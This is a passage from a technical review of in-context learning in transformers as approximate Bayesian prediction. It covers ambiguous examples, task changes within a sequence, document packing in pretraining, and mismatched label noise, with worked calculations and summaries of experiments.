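The argument assumes that the network does not simply store the data in its weights, so Elmoznino and colleagues consider training on many different tasks. It also assumes that the network's architecture and training are good enough to reach a low loss, and that what the network learned carries over to new tasks.

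Their experiments support the argument on narrow families of tasks. They trained the same kind of transformer either to predict the next example or to reproduce an example already in its context. Training on the next example gave better predictions when the context was short, and the two methods did equally well when it was long. Given 15 noisy points from a line or a cubic curve, the network trained to reproduce examples fitted needlessly complicated polynomials. The ability may not carry over to a new task. On Mastermind, a code-breaking game, GPT-4 did worse than a baseline that ignored the current guess and used only how often each answer had occurred so far.

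When the examples fit more than one task equally well, though, the compression argument favors the same task as the prior. By the prior-mass bound, the mixture needs at most log₂(1/p(t)) more bits than a code that knows the task. This term, which has the same role as K(p), is 0.3 bits for a task with prior probability 4/5 and 2.3 bits for one with 1/5. If most training sequences followed the more complicated of two rules, the network with the lowest loss would favor that rule when the examples fit both.

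Bayes' rule favours simplicity when one family of tasks contains another. Suppose a coin is either fair or has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the two cases have equal prior probability. After ten flips with five heads, the odds are 2.7 to 1 for the fair coin, and after 100 flips with 50 heads they are 8 to 1. The unknown-bias family can match the data just as well, but it spreads its probability over many biases that do not fit. The odds grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of flips, because that family also contains coins that are almost exactly fair.

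Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (*In-Context Occam's Razor*, 2025) found that small transformers prefer the simpler task when the examples fit both. They trained a network on Markov chains in which each token depended either on the previous token or on the previous three, with both kinds equally common. Any chain of the first kind is a special case of the second, so its sequences fit both kinds. On new sequences, the network counted what had followed earlier occurrences of the last token when that was enough to predict the next one, and of the last three tokens when it was not.

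They also gave GPT-4 bit strings whose labels fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits", and it consistently followed the copying rule. Copying is simpler, but it is probably also far more common in text, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4 favoured the rule for its simplicity or its frequency. The coin argument doesn't help with the cities either, because neither rule contains the other.

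### Tests with ambiguous examples

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested people and models on sentences with two features each. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location, and the label X or Y could depend on either. Participants and models labelled 20 sentences one at a time and saw the correct label after each. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, did better than the human participants, while the original GPT-3 model, davinci, did much worse. All of them fell well short of an ideal learner.

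Further training on only 272 ambiguous prompts closed the gap between davinci and text-davinci-002, even on pairs of features absent from that training. The same amount of training on prompts in which only one feature varied did not help. A network apparently learns to look for evidence that distinguishes between tasks only if its training data contain ambiguity to resolve. Similarly, the transformers of Wibisono and Wang, which had trained on a single pattern, never learned to choose between patterns.

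Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used real text in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Each prompt held 16 examples whose labels could be explained equally well by either of two features. For instance, if positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, the labels could indicate sentiment or topic. They then tested the models on 1,200 texts for which the two features gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both davinci and text-davinci-002 labelled texts by sentiment far more often than by features such as length or punctuation. On tasks that involved judging pairs of texts, davinci tended to use superficial features such as shared words, whereas text-davinci-002 more often did the task the dataset was made for.

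They then replaced half of the examples with ones that fitted only the less conventional feature. The share of text-davinci-002's answers that followed this feature rose from 30.5% to 51.6%. An ideal predictor choosing between the two rules would have shifted much further towards the less conventional one. Even if it expected 10% of labels to be wrong, each replacement example would multiply the odds in favour of that rule by 9, and eight of them would multiply the odds by 43 million.

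Part of the shortfall may come from features that the model could not detect well, but that does not explain its results on genre (government documents or fiction). Label words related to genre raised the share of answers based on genre from 28.7% to 95.5%, so the model could recognise it. Eight separating examples raised the share only to 66.0%. The model seems to have had a strong prior preference and also to have used the evidence in the examples poorly.

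These results describe models from 2022 and earlier. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) tested models with 30 and 235 billion parameters on two tasks. The prompts contained two, four or eight examples, drawn either from a pool that fitted several rules or from one that identified a single rule. The queries were the same for both pools. Accuracy was higher when the examples identified the rule, and the gap generally widened with more examples. This is expected if ambiguous examples leave the odds unchanged. Tong and colleagues report the same test in almost the same words, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

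*When Context Misleads* (2026) introduces a benchmark for a different kind of ambiguity, in which the examples establish a rule but not where it applies. Every example follows an artificial rule, but the query asks for the answer that is true in the real world. The benchmark measures how often a model gives that answer instead of the artificial one. The examples fit "use the artificial rule everywhere" and "use it only in the examples" equally well, so the model can choose between them only by using its prior and the wording of the query.

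### When the rivals agree on the query

If the query in the list of cities is Italy, both rules give Rome. The posterior predictive is then the same whatever weights the two rules have, so the predictor can be right even when the task is uncertain.

Tamkin and colleagues' ideal learner leaves this out because it guesses at random until the examples identify the feature. Suppose the two features vary independently and the first sentence, with a person indoors, has the label X. Whichever feature matters, a second sentence with a person indoors must also be X, and one with an animal outdoors must be Y. A Bayesian predictor would therefore be certain on half of the queries and guess on the rest, which gives 75% accuracy instead of 50%.

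Bounds on the number of examples needed to identify a task depend on the closest rival task. Richer priors include closer rivals, and a continuous prior includes rivals arbitrarily close to the true task, so no finite number of examples can exclude them all. The prior-mass bound still holds because it limits total regret and does not require the predictor to identify the task. In the cities example, it limits total regret to 0.22 nats if the rule is "capital" and 1.6 nats if it is "largest city".

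However, the bound does not determine when that loss occurs. Examples on which the rules agree add no regret, whether there are four or 400, so nearly all the regret comes from the first case where the rules disagree, which may be the user's query. Replacing one of the four examples with "Turkey – Ankara" would do more to prevent an error on the query than adding any number of countries like France.

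## What if the task changes within a sequence?

More examples help a predictor identify a task only if they all come from that task. If the task changes partway through a sequence, the earlier examples are evidence for a task that no longer applies, and a predictor that assumes one task per sequence would not discount them.

Suppose a coin gives 90 heads in 100 tosses. Its probability of heads then drops to 0.1, and the next ten tosses give one head. A standard forecast for a coin of unknown bias is the number of heads plus one half, divided by the number of tosses plus one. Over all 110 tosses this gives 91.5/111, or 0.82. If the counts restart at the change, the same rule gives 1.5/11, or 0.14. Compared with a forecast of 0.1, the first forecast's expected log loss is about 1.26 nats per toss higher, and the second's is less than 0.01 higher. Without a restart, the forecast takes about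 100 tosses after the change to fall to one half and about 700 to fall to 0.2.

The counting rule is itself a posterior predictive. Its prior allows every bias, with somewhat more weight near 0 and 1, so both 0.9 and 0.1 are in the support, but it excludes a change from one to the other within a sequence.

### Averaging over possible change points

One remedy is to include the times of the changes in the hidden task. Genewein and colleagues studied piecewise-stationary sources, where each segment of a sequence has its own fixed distribution and the boundaries are unmarked. In their experiments, each segment was a series of flips of a new coin. The task is then the list of change points and coin biases, and the posterior predictive under this larger prior is optimal for the same reason as before.

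In the coin example, the last ten tosses are about 700,000 times more likely if the counts restart than if they continue. Even if a change at exactly that point were a thousand times less likely a priori than no change, the posterior odds would favour it by about 700 to 1. The predictor doesn't need to identify when the change happened, because it averages the forecasts for all possible change points.

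The difficulty is that there are 2²⁵⁵ ways to cut 256 flips into segments. Partition tree weighting, one of the two exact methods that Genewein and colleagues used for comparison, keeps the sum over these manageable by restricting where cuts can fall. Its prior cuts the sequence in the middle with probability 1/2, then does the same to each resulting half, down to single flips. Under this prior, half of all 256-flip sequences have no change, but the average is four changes.

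This prior makes some changes much easier to detect than others. A single cut in the middle has a prior probability of 1/8, because it takes one decision to cut and two to stop. A change after flip 100 requires six cuts, five of them at places where nothing changed, and that arrangement has a prior probability of 1/8,192. By the prior-mass bound, not knowing the cuts adds at most 2.1 nats of loss in the first case and 9.0 in the second. In the second case, the predictor also has to learn the bias separately in seven segments instead of two.

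The other exact method, due to Willems, averages over every possible set of cuts, and its running time grows with the square of the sequence length. Under its prior, a change becomes less likely the longer the current segment has lasted.

Genewein and colleagues trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on sequences from each prior, then compared their total regret on 10,000 new sequences with that of the exact method for that prior. On data from Willems's prior, every network matched the exact method almost perfectly, regardless of its random starting weights. On data from the partition-tree prior, the best run of each type came close to the optimum, though the simplest recurrent network had a slightly larger error. When all segments had the same length, the networks learned to anticipate the changes and did as well as a predictor that is given the change times.

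The networks also acquired the weaknesses of their priors. On sequences with randomly chosen segment lengths, those trained on Willems's prior performed much like Willems's method. Those trained on the partition-tree prior were slightly more robust than the exact method, but this advantage was smaller for networks that had imitated the method more closely. In one test, a recurrent network trained on 256-flip sequences received 512 flips with no change. Its loss exceeded that of the exact method by the most around flips 128 and 384. Changes in training had been most likely after flip 128, and the network apparently still predicted as if one were likely there.

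Performance declined on sequences longer than those used in training, and in one 512-flip example the transformer predicted poorly from flip 256 onward. These experiments cover only coin flips and four ways of placing the changes. Genewein and colleagues expect the results to extend to richer segments, but call this speculative because the exact predictor usually takes too much computation.

### When old evidence is still useful

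Regression with a single change allows the same comparison. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained transformers on 30 input–output pairs whose weight vector changed once, at a random point between the 10th and the 20th pair. Once a change has occurred, the Bayesian forecast is

forecast = Σₖ P(change after pair k | data) · (ridge forecast from the pairs after k)

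When the task changed after pair 12, the transformers closely followed this average. A network that received the change point in advance closely matched ridge regression on the current segment alone. It also did better than the others before the change, because they had to allow for the possibility that the task had already changed.

Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can approximate the Bayesian average as closely as desired. In their construction, the number of attention heads (the units that look up earlier positions) grows with the number of possible change points, and one head is enough when the change point is known. In their proof sketch, they drop the likelihood of the pairs before the change because they say it cancels, but it doesn't, since it depends on where the change is. The error is easy to fix because the construction already computes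 the running sums needed for that likelihood.

Old evidence can still be useful after the task changes. In another experiment, the second weight vector was approximately the negative of the first. If the old weight was 3, a good estimate of the new one before any new examples is roughly −3, whereas a predictor that restarts would estimate 0. The trained transformer matched a baseline that reverses the sign of the old estimate and carries it over. How useful old evidence is therefore depends on the prior over pairs of successive tasks, and a network can also learn how those tasks are related.

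Some tasks drift steadily instead of jumping, so there is no single point at which a restart would help. In *Learning to Adapt*, Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026) analyse regression tasks that follow an autoregressive process, in which each step's task depends on the previous one plus a random change. They show that gated linear attention, which can reduce the influence of older inputs, lowers both training and test error by learning to favour recent examples.

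### Networks that never saw a change

The training data for all these networks included changing tasks. Feder and Urbanke tested what happens without such training, using their product source, in which each token stands for a pair of independent values. In training, the two tables of transition probabilities, one for each value, stayed the same throughout a sequence. In the test, they replaced one or both tables after 256 tokens without marking the change.

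A Bayesian predictor with the training prior keeps counting as if nothing had happened, and the transformer did nearly the same. These are the regrets after 1,024 tokens, for sources with strongly uneven probabilities:

| Test source | Transformer (bits) | Bayesian predictor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.066 | 0.062 |
| One new table | 0.239 | 0.236 |
| Two new tables | 0.416 | 0.417 |

By then, three quarters of the context came from the new source. With two new tables, the transformer's regret was still more than six times its regret without a change.

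The theory also predicts that two new tables add exactly twice as much regret as one, since the two values are independent and the predictor treats them separately. One new table added 0.173 bits to the transformer's regret, which implies 0.345 for two, and the measured increase was 0.350. The close match in the table is more direct evidence for Bayesian prediction than this doubling, which any predictor would show if it handled the two values separately and in the same way.

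Feder and Urbanke's two coin networks, one trained on biases 0.2 and 0.8 and the other on any bias, show how the training prior affects recovery. The test coin had a bias of 0.2 at first and 0.8 later. After 256 flips, the transformers' regrets in bits were as follows:

| Biases in training | Change after 64 flips | Change after 128 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.0006 | 0.598 |
| Any from 0 to 1 | 0.080 | 0.276 |

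With only two possible coins, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so the odds depend on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. After 128 flips at 0.2, tails lead by about 77, and it takes another 128 flips at 0.8 to erase that lead. The forecast then switches abruptly from one coin to the other. If the change comes after 64 flips, the forecast switches around flip 128 and has fully recovered long before flip 256. With the broad prior, the forecast moves gradually towards the new bias and is still some distance from it at the end.

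The network trained on two coins had regret that differed from the exact predictor's by up to 0.17 bits in the period after the change, when the sequences were unlike anything in its training.

In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear functions of two inputs and functions of the squared inputs, but never both in one sequence. At test time, a prompt contained up to 20 examples of one kind of function, then up to 20 of the other. The more linear examples came first, the worse the later quadratic predictions were. Additional quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the one before.

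The order of training also mattered. Networks trained first on one kind of function and then only on the kind used after the switch recovered fastest. Those trained on a random alternation of the two recovered worst, which Rød and colleagues found surprising. This may be because random alternation teaches a network to infer the kind of function from the context, so the early linear examples count as strong evidence against quadratic functions. A network trained only on quadratic functions in the second half of its training would give less weight to linear functions, and may have partly forgotten them.

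Old context can also interfere with a language model's answers. Rød and colleagues cite an experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which Vicuna-13B answered questions about short stories. It answered every question correctly when each story had its own context, but only about 75% when the context held eight stories. Removing the older stories kept accuracy stable, while summarising them did not help. The subject matter changed but the task did not, so the experiment doesn't show that the model inferred the wrong task.

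### Prompts that mix several tasks

A prompt can also switch tasks from one example to the next. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on prompts that mixed three or four tasks, with 20 examples of each in random order. In one set, some examples gave a sum in digits, and others gave it in English, French or Spanish words. The models usually gave substantial probability to the correct answers for at least two of the tasks, which Xiong and colleagues call task superposition.

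The probabilities did not match the mixture exactly. For the query 91 + 83, Llama 3 gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%, although each task had supplied a quarter of the examples. When the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word in lower or upper case, all three models gave the last-letter answers almost no probability.

The clearest results come from a small GPT-2 model that Xiong and colleagues trained from scratch. Each input was a string of eight different characters, and each task was to return the character at a fixed position. The position stayed the same within each training sequence. At test time, the prompt mixed examples that returned the second character with examples that returned the sixth. The model's probabilities for the two answers followed the proportions of the two kinds of examples, so an even mixture gave about 50% each.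 The same happened with tasks that added a fixed number to the input.

A posterior over single tasks behaves differently. Suppose 12 of 20 examples return the second character and 8 return the sixth. If each task allows a 1% chance of the other task's answer, each example multiplies the odds of its own task by 99. The lead of four examples gives the second character odds of 99⁴, or about 96 million to 1, whereas a model that tracks the mixture gives it a probability of about 60%. The two agree only when both tasks have the same number of examples and the same prior probability.

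In a pretrained model, even a small difference in evidence per example can break the tie. If each example of one task provides 0.2 nats more evidence than each example of another, 20 examples of each shift the odds by a factor of about 55. The balanced outputs of the larger models are therefore also hard to explain with a posterior over single tasks.

A different prior does predict them. Under this prior, the task is drawn anew for each example in fixed but unknown proportions, and all proportions are equally likely beforehand. If 12 of 20 examples use the second character, the forecast for that character is 13/22, or 59%. But the small GPT-2 model's training data contained no sequences in which the task changes, so the model cannot have learned this prior from that data.

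Its training did not rule out this behaviour either. When tasks are error-free, a mixed prompt has probability zero under every training task, so the training loss does not constrain the network's response to it. Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer transformer can identify the task each example follows, average the results and use that average to weight its answers. If a prompt contains only one task, all the examples agree, and averaging gives the same answer as multiplying the evidence. A network could therefore learn to average because that is enough for training, and track mixtures as a side effect. The proof does not establish that trained networks use this method.

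The activations of Llama 3 8B are consistent with averaging. A task vector is the internal activation that encodes the task. When a prompt mixed examples of two tasks, its task vector lay roughly on the line between the vectors for each task alone. Inserting a weighted average of those two vectors into the network also produced a mixture of answers, but compared with mixed prompts, the proportions followed the weights less closely and more probability went to irrelevant outputs. Xiong and colleagues conclude that combining task vectors explains only part of the effect.

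Among Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models generally handled more tasks at once and matched the task proportions in the prompt more closely. The mixture usually disappears after the first token of the answer. For example, once a model has begun to write a number in French, it tends to continue with only that task.

### Unrelated documents in one training window

Pretraining sequences do contain abrupt task changes, because developers usually join documents into sequences of fixed length, with a special token between them. This practice, called packing, can put a news article, a computer program and a recipe into one sequence. The model usually predicts each token from everything before it in the sequence, including the unrelated documents.

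Random packing would not worsen an ideal predictor's forecasts. Because the documents are independent and the separator marks each change, the best forecast after a separator ignores everything before it. This is the easy case in the analysis by Dudley and colleagues, where the change point is known. A real network has to learn to ignore the earlier documents, and may not do so completely.

Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, measured the effect by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 150 billion tokens, packed in different ways. They filled windows with random documents, with documents from one source such as Wikipedia or GitHub, or with documents that shared many distinctive words. A fourth model used masking, which prevents it from using any text outside the current document. They tested all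 four on separate documents and on factual questions whose answers the models had to recall. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better:

| Training windows | Perplexity, 2,048 tokens | Perplexity, 8,192 tokens | Correct answers, 2,048 tokens | Correct answers, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 9.17 | 9.07 | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Same source | 8.83 | 8.85 | 11.1% | 7.9% |
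| Similar documents | 8.55 | 8.29 | 11.3% | 8.2% |
| Masked | 8.41 | 8.08 | 11.6% | 11.0% |

Masking reduced the loss by 0.09 nats per token with the short window and 0.12 with the long one, compared with random packing. The effect was largest on code, where perplexity fell from 7.5 to 5.0 with the long window. Masking slowed training by about 4%.

Part of this advantage may come from testing each document on its own. The masked model had always processed documents that way, while the other models had learned to predict most documents with unrelated text in front of them.

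Grouping similar documents also improved in-context learning, raising average accuracy on seven text classification datasets by about 11% relative to random packing. The prompts contained 20 solved examples for the short window and 48 for the long one. The models trained on random documents or on a single source gained nothing from the additional examples, as one would expect if training had taught them that distant text is usually irrelevant.

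Grouping similar documents could help by reducing distraction and by letting patterns recur across documents, much as parallel structures recur within one. A window of similar documents resembles a few-shot prompt, with abrupt joins but a shared subject or format. The masked model helps to separate these explanations because it cannot learn from repetition across documents. Zhao and colleagues report that with the short window it was about as accurate as the model trained on similar documents, and with the long window it was significantly more accurate. Less distraction therefore seems to account for much of the benefit, although repetition might be more valuable with a better way of finding related documents.

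Masking makes each training sequence a single document, as the theories assume, but a document can still contain more than one task. An article can move from a narrative to a table and then to a list of references, often without a separator that a mask could use.

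## What if the label noise is not the noise the theory assumes?

A surprising answer in a list of examples may mean that the task has changed or that someone made a mistake. To tell these apart, a predictor needs a noise model, the part of each task that specifies how often and how far the outputs stray from the rule. Theories of in-context regression usually give the predictor the true noise model.

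### Penalty and confidence

In linear regression, the assumed noise variance sets both the ridge penalty and the speed at which the posterior narrows. Take a single weight with prior variance 1, n examples at x = 1 and an assumed noise variance s:

estimate = Σy / (n + s)

posterior variance = s / (n + s)

If the true noise variance is v, the expected squared error of the estimate is

(s² + n·v) / (n + s)²

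This equals the posterior variance when s = v. With four examples, the possible combinations of 0.25 and 4 give these values:

| Assumed noise variance | True noise variance | Posterior variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

In the second row, the predictor gives the labels far too much weight. Its error is 0.89, compared with 0.50 for the correct penalty and 1 for always guessing zero. Its posterior variance of 0.06 is also 15 times too small.

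With more examples, the wrong penalty barely affects the accuracy of the estimate, but the posterior remains overconfident. After 100 examples, the error is 0.040 with the wrong penalty and 0.038 with the right one. But the posterior variance is 0.0025, still 16 times too small, and an interval meant to contain the true weight 95% of the time contains it about 38% of the time.

Overconfidence does more damage when the predictor must choose between separate tasks. Suppose the weight is either 1 or −1, with equal prior probability, and the first example is x = 1, y = −1. An assumed noise variance of 0.25 gives odds of e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1, in favour of −1, while the true variance of 4 gives odds of only 1.6 to 1. If the weight is 1, noise with variance 4 makes the first output negative 31% of the time.

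### Where a misspecified posterior ends up

When no task in the prior has the right noise, the posterior can still converge. Each example changes the log odds between two tasks by an average of

KL(truth ‖ task B) − KL(truth ‖ task A)

in favour of task A, so the evidence builds up for whichever task is closer to the truth in KL divergence. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, states the general result for classification. Under certain conditions on the prior, the posterior predictive converges to the forecast of a task in the support that is as close to the truth as any other. Statisticians call this task the KL projection of the truth.

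When a regression model assumes Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the closest task is the one with the smallest average squared error. If the real noise averages to zero at every input, that task is the true weight vector, whatever the shape or size of the noise. This is why the estimate in the example above recovers. If the errors depend on the input and do not average to zero, the closest task can be a different weight vector, and more examples then increase the predictor's confidence in the wrong answer.

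Nagler warns that the theorem does not carry over to a trained network, which only approximates the posterior predictive, and only for the context lengths used in training. The theorem also describes behavior in the limit of infinite data, and a predictor can be badly wrong with finite data.

### A case where accurate examples do harm

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) found such a failure in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. In one example, the true curve is a flat line at zero, and the Bayesian model includes polynomials of degree up to 50. About half of the 100 data points have ordinary noise, and the others all lie exactly on the true curve, at (0, 0). But the model assumes the same noise variance everywhere.

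The exact points made the fit worse, although one would expect them to help. The posterior favoured complicated polynomials, and the fitted curve swung up and down between the points. The same method did well when Grünwald and van Ommen gave it only the noisy half of the data.

This happens because a mixture of tasks can be closer to the truth than any single task. Suppose half of the examples have x = 0 and y = 0, while the other half have noise of variance 2. The best single task with the same noise variance at every x has a variance of 1, and its average log loss is 1.42 nats per example. Now suppose instead that the posterior is spread over many weight vectors and the noise variance is 0.1. At x = 0 all these vectors give the same forecast, so the combined forecast stays narrow. Elsewhere they disagree, which widens it. If the disagreement brings the total variance to 2 on the noisy examples,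 the average loss falls to 0.77 nats.

Log loss therefore favors a posterior that stays spread over weight vectors that individually predict poorly. With a fixed number of variables, the convergence result still applies and the fit eventually recovers. Grünwald and van Ommen found that when the number of variables is not fixed, the posterior can move to worse and more complicated models as the amount of data grows.

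Their repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, which they call the learning rate (it has nothing to do with the step size in training a network):

p(t | data) ∝ p(t) · p(data | t)^η

With η = 1/2, two examples count as much as one did before. For Gaussian noise, using η has the same effect on the posterior as dividing the assumed noise variance by η. With four examples at x = 1, setting η to 1/16 effectively raises the assumed variance from 0.25 to the correct value of 4 and lowers the expected error from 0.89 to 0.50.

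The right η depends on the data, so Grünwald and van Ommen choose it by going through the examples in order and testing how well each value predicts the next example. They score the average loss of the individual tasks in the posterior, not the loss of the averaged forecast, which removes the reward for mixing bad tasks. In the polynomial example, this method gave an η of about 0.4 and a good fit. But if the noise model is correct, a smaller η slows learning for no benefit.

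A network trained on log loss has no adjustable η. Its ideal predictor uses the ordinary posterior (η = 1) for the noise in its training data. Any caution about other kinds of noise has to come from variety in that data or from the way the network generalises.

### Networks trained on several noise levels

The simplest way to vary the noise is to draw a separate noise level for each training sequence. The noise level becomes part of the hidden task, as change points did for sequences with several segments. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed this case for K possible noise levels in *Transformers as Statisticians*. The Bayes-optimal predictor averages K ridge regressions, one for each level, with weights that depend on the data in a complicated way.

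Bai and colleagues prove that a transformer can come close to this optimum with a simpler, standard statistical method. It divides the examples into two parts, fits all K ridge regressions on one part, and tests them on the other. It then averages the predictions of the regressions with nearly the lowest test error. The number of attention heads grows in proportion to K, and the number of layers grows with the logarithm of N, the number of examples. The excess error is at most a constant times (ln K / N)^(1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many examples.

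The theorem proves that suitable weights exist for an attention layer slightly different from the standard one, but not that training finds them. Bai and colleagues therefore trained a transformer on a mixture of two noise levels, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. After 20 examples, the transformer's error was close to the optimum for each level, and it beat ridge regression with any single fixed penalty.

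*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, by Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), extends the test to a continuous range of noise levels. The networks were linear transformers, which lack the softmax of standard attention. Each sequence contained 20 examples of regression in 10 dimensions and had its own noise level, drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum set as high as 7. The paper compares the networks with ridge regression with a constant penalty, an adaptive version that estimates the noise from the errors of a least-squares fit, and a tuned adaptive version with two further adjustments.

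Linear transformers with two layers behaved as if every sequence had the same medium noise level. With four layers, they beat the adaptive version when the maximum noise level was 4 or more. With five or more layers, they matched or beat the tuned version.

Vladymyrov and colleagues also worked out how the networks adapt. When the inputs are roughly uncorrelated, ridge regression with n examples shrinks the least-squares estimate by a factor of about n/(n + σ²). For 20 examples, this factor is 0.95 at a noise level of 1, 0.69 at 3 and 0.44 at 5. A layer can produce this shrinkage by scaling down its outputs when the sum of squared labels in the prompt is large, since noise makes the labels larger. Another combination of weights takes smaller gradient descent steps when the noise is high.

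Large outputs can come from noise or from a large weight vector, so the sum of squares helps estimate the noise only because the Gaussian prior fixes the usual size of the weights. The network's noise estimate therefore depends on its task prior. Text has no comparable standard for how strong the pattern in a set of examples should be.

In classification, noise means wrong labels. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, trained small transformers on problems with three classes and 64 labelled examples. In one version, each label had a 30% chance of being changed to one of the other two classes at random. The transformers' accuracy was comparable to that of logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, two standard classifiers.

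Lutz and colleagues had already extracted an update rule from networks trained on correct labels. At each layer, an example moves towards a weighted average of the others, with more weight on those that have similar features or the same label. Networks retrained on the noisy labels learned the same kind of rule. The averaging makes them robust because 70% of the labels in each class remain correct and only 15% go to each of the wrong classes, so the errors largely cancel. This depends on the errors being scattered, and Lutz and colleagues did not test errors concentrated in one kind of example.

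All these networks were tested with the same noise they were trained on. In the regression problems, the noise had the same strength throughout each sequence, and in the classification problems, every label was equally likely to be corrupted. The experiments therefore leave out the uneven noise that misled Grünwald and van Ommen's Bayesian predictor.

### Noise that appears only at test

Networks perform worse at noise levels absent from training. The transformers that Bai and colleagues trained on a single level, either 0.1 or 0.5, were nearly optimal at that level and worse at the other. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained two kinds of linear transformer on levels 1 and 3 only. The kind with more adjustable weights had lower error than the other at those two levels but did worse at levels between and outside them.

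In the linear attention layer that Wu and colleagues analysed, we can see directly why adaptation fails. For a single input with variance 1 and a prior variance of 1, their optimal step size after training on N examples per sequence is

Γ = N / (N + 2 + σ²)

With four examples, this number is 0.64 when the noise variance is 0.25 and 0.40 when it is 4. Training fixes the number in the weights, and nothing in the prompt can change it. The guarantee of near-optimal prediction therefore assumes that test prompts have the same noise variance as the training data.

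Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, tried a wider range of noise. They trained a transformer on noise-free regression in 20 dimensions, then added six kinds of noise to the test prompts. For each kind they estimated the noise setting σ up to which the network did about as well as without noise:

| Noise | Effect on the label | Highest tolerated σ |
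|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Adds a normally distributed error | 0.45 |
| Uniform | Adds an error from a fixed range around zero | 1.10 |
| Exponential | Adds a positive error, occasionally large | 0.39 |
| Poisson | Adds a whole number, zero or more | 0.43 |
| Multiplicative | Adds an error proportional to the label | 0.23 |
| Salt-and-pepper | Moves a few labels by one of two set amounts | 0.22 |

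On the first four types of noise, the transformer outperformed simple methods such as least squares. On multiplicative and salt-and-pepper noise, it did worse than those methods and even worse than always answering zero. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a departure from symmetric noise, but their grouping is mistaken, because exponential and Poisson noise only push labels upwards and so aren't symmetric.

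Multiplicative noise is strong for large labels and almost absent for labels near zero, so unevenness is a more plausible explanation for its effect. But the multiplicative setting also adds more noise overall. Labels in this problem have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a multiplicative setting of 0.23 means a typical error of about 1.0, more than twice the tolerated Gaussian error. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of uneven noise from that of more noise.

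Cheng and colleagues describe least squares as the optimal method, which is true only without noise. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, least squares fits the label noise exactly, and its prediction error becomes enormous. The transformer's error kept falling at that point. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty would be a harder test, and without it the experiment does not show that the network estimates the noise.

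For noise-free training data, the Bayes-optimal predictor is least squares. The network did better than least squares on noisy prompts because it had not fully learned to treat the labels as exact. Falling short of the optimum made it more robust here, as it did for regression vectors from outside the training region.

Training with strong Gaussian noise helped further, clearly outperforming training with little or no noise when the test noise had a standard deviation above 0.5. On clean prompts, it barely hurt the two larger network sizes but made the smallest noticeably worse. This agrees with the table of four cases at the start, where assuming too much noise raised the error by 0.21 and assuming too little raised it by 0.39.

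### Wrong labels in text

A predictor does not have to be Bayesian to average out scattered errors. Nagler proves that if changing one of n examples changes a network's forecast by at most a constant times 1/n^α, then the random part of the forecast shrinks like n^(1/2−α), which is 1/√n when α = 1. This holds for any fixed network with that property, whatever noise it trained on. But the forecast settles on its own average for data of that kind, so if the errors have shifted that average, adding more examples will not correct it.

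Errors in text are often of this second sort, because they have causes. People who label reviews tend to misread the same sarcastic ones. A program that labels them by counting cheerful words mislabels the same sentences every time. A misconception appears on many pages in the same form, and websites copy one another's errors.

Suppose a prompt contains 100 reviews, of which ten are sarcastic, and a careless annotator has labelled all ten as positive. One candidate task is to label the intended sentiment, and the other is to label the literal wording. Each allows 10% of labels to be wrong. The two tasks give the same labels for 90 reviews, and on the other ten every label fits the literal wording, so the odds shift towards that task by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If the ten errors were scattered at random over the 100 reviews, about nine of the sarcastic ones would have the right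 label, and the odds would shift towards the intended sentiment by a factor of about 43 million.

Both prompts contain 10% wrong labels. For a predictor, labels with systematic errors define a different task, which describes the examples better than the intended task does. Choosing the literal rule is correct if the aim is to predict how this annotator will label the next review, and is a mistake only because the user wants the intended task.

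Copied errors create a different problem because the examples are no longer independent. If five pages repeat one mistaken entry, a predictor that treats them as independent counts the mistake five times. A learning rate of 1/5 restores the correct posterior when every entry in a prompt appears five times, but no single rate is right for all entries when only some are copied.

### The random-label experiments

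The well-known 2022 paper *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, by Min, Lyu and colleagues, seemed to suggest that labels in a prompt hardly matter. The researchers replaced the correct labels with random ones in 16-example prompts for language models, including GPT-3. Across 26 datasets, the score usually fell by no more than five percentage points and stayed well above the score without examples. The examples helped mostly by showing the models what kind of text to expect, the set of possible labels and the format.

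Cheng and colleagues cite this result as a sign that training on a noisy corpus makes language models robust to wrong labels. But a model cannot recover a rule from labels that contain no information about it. The models must have identified the task from the rest of the prompt and used a connection between texts and labels that they already knew. This fits the idea that models retrieve a familiar task from a prior, and it provides little evidence about learning from noisy examples.

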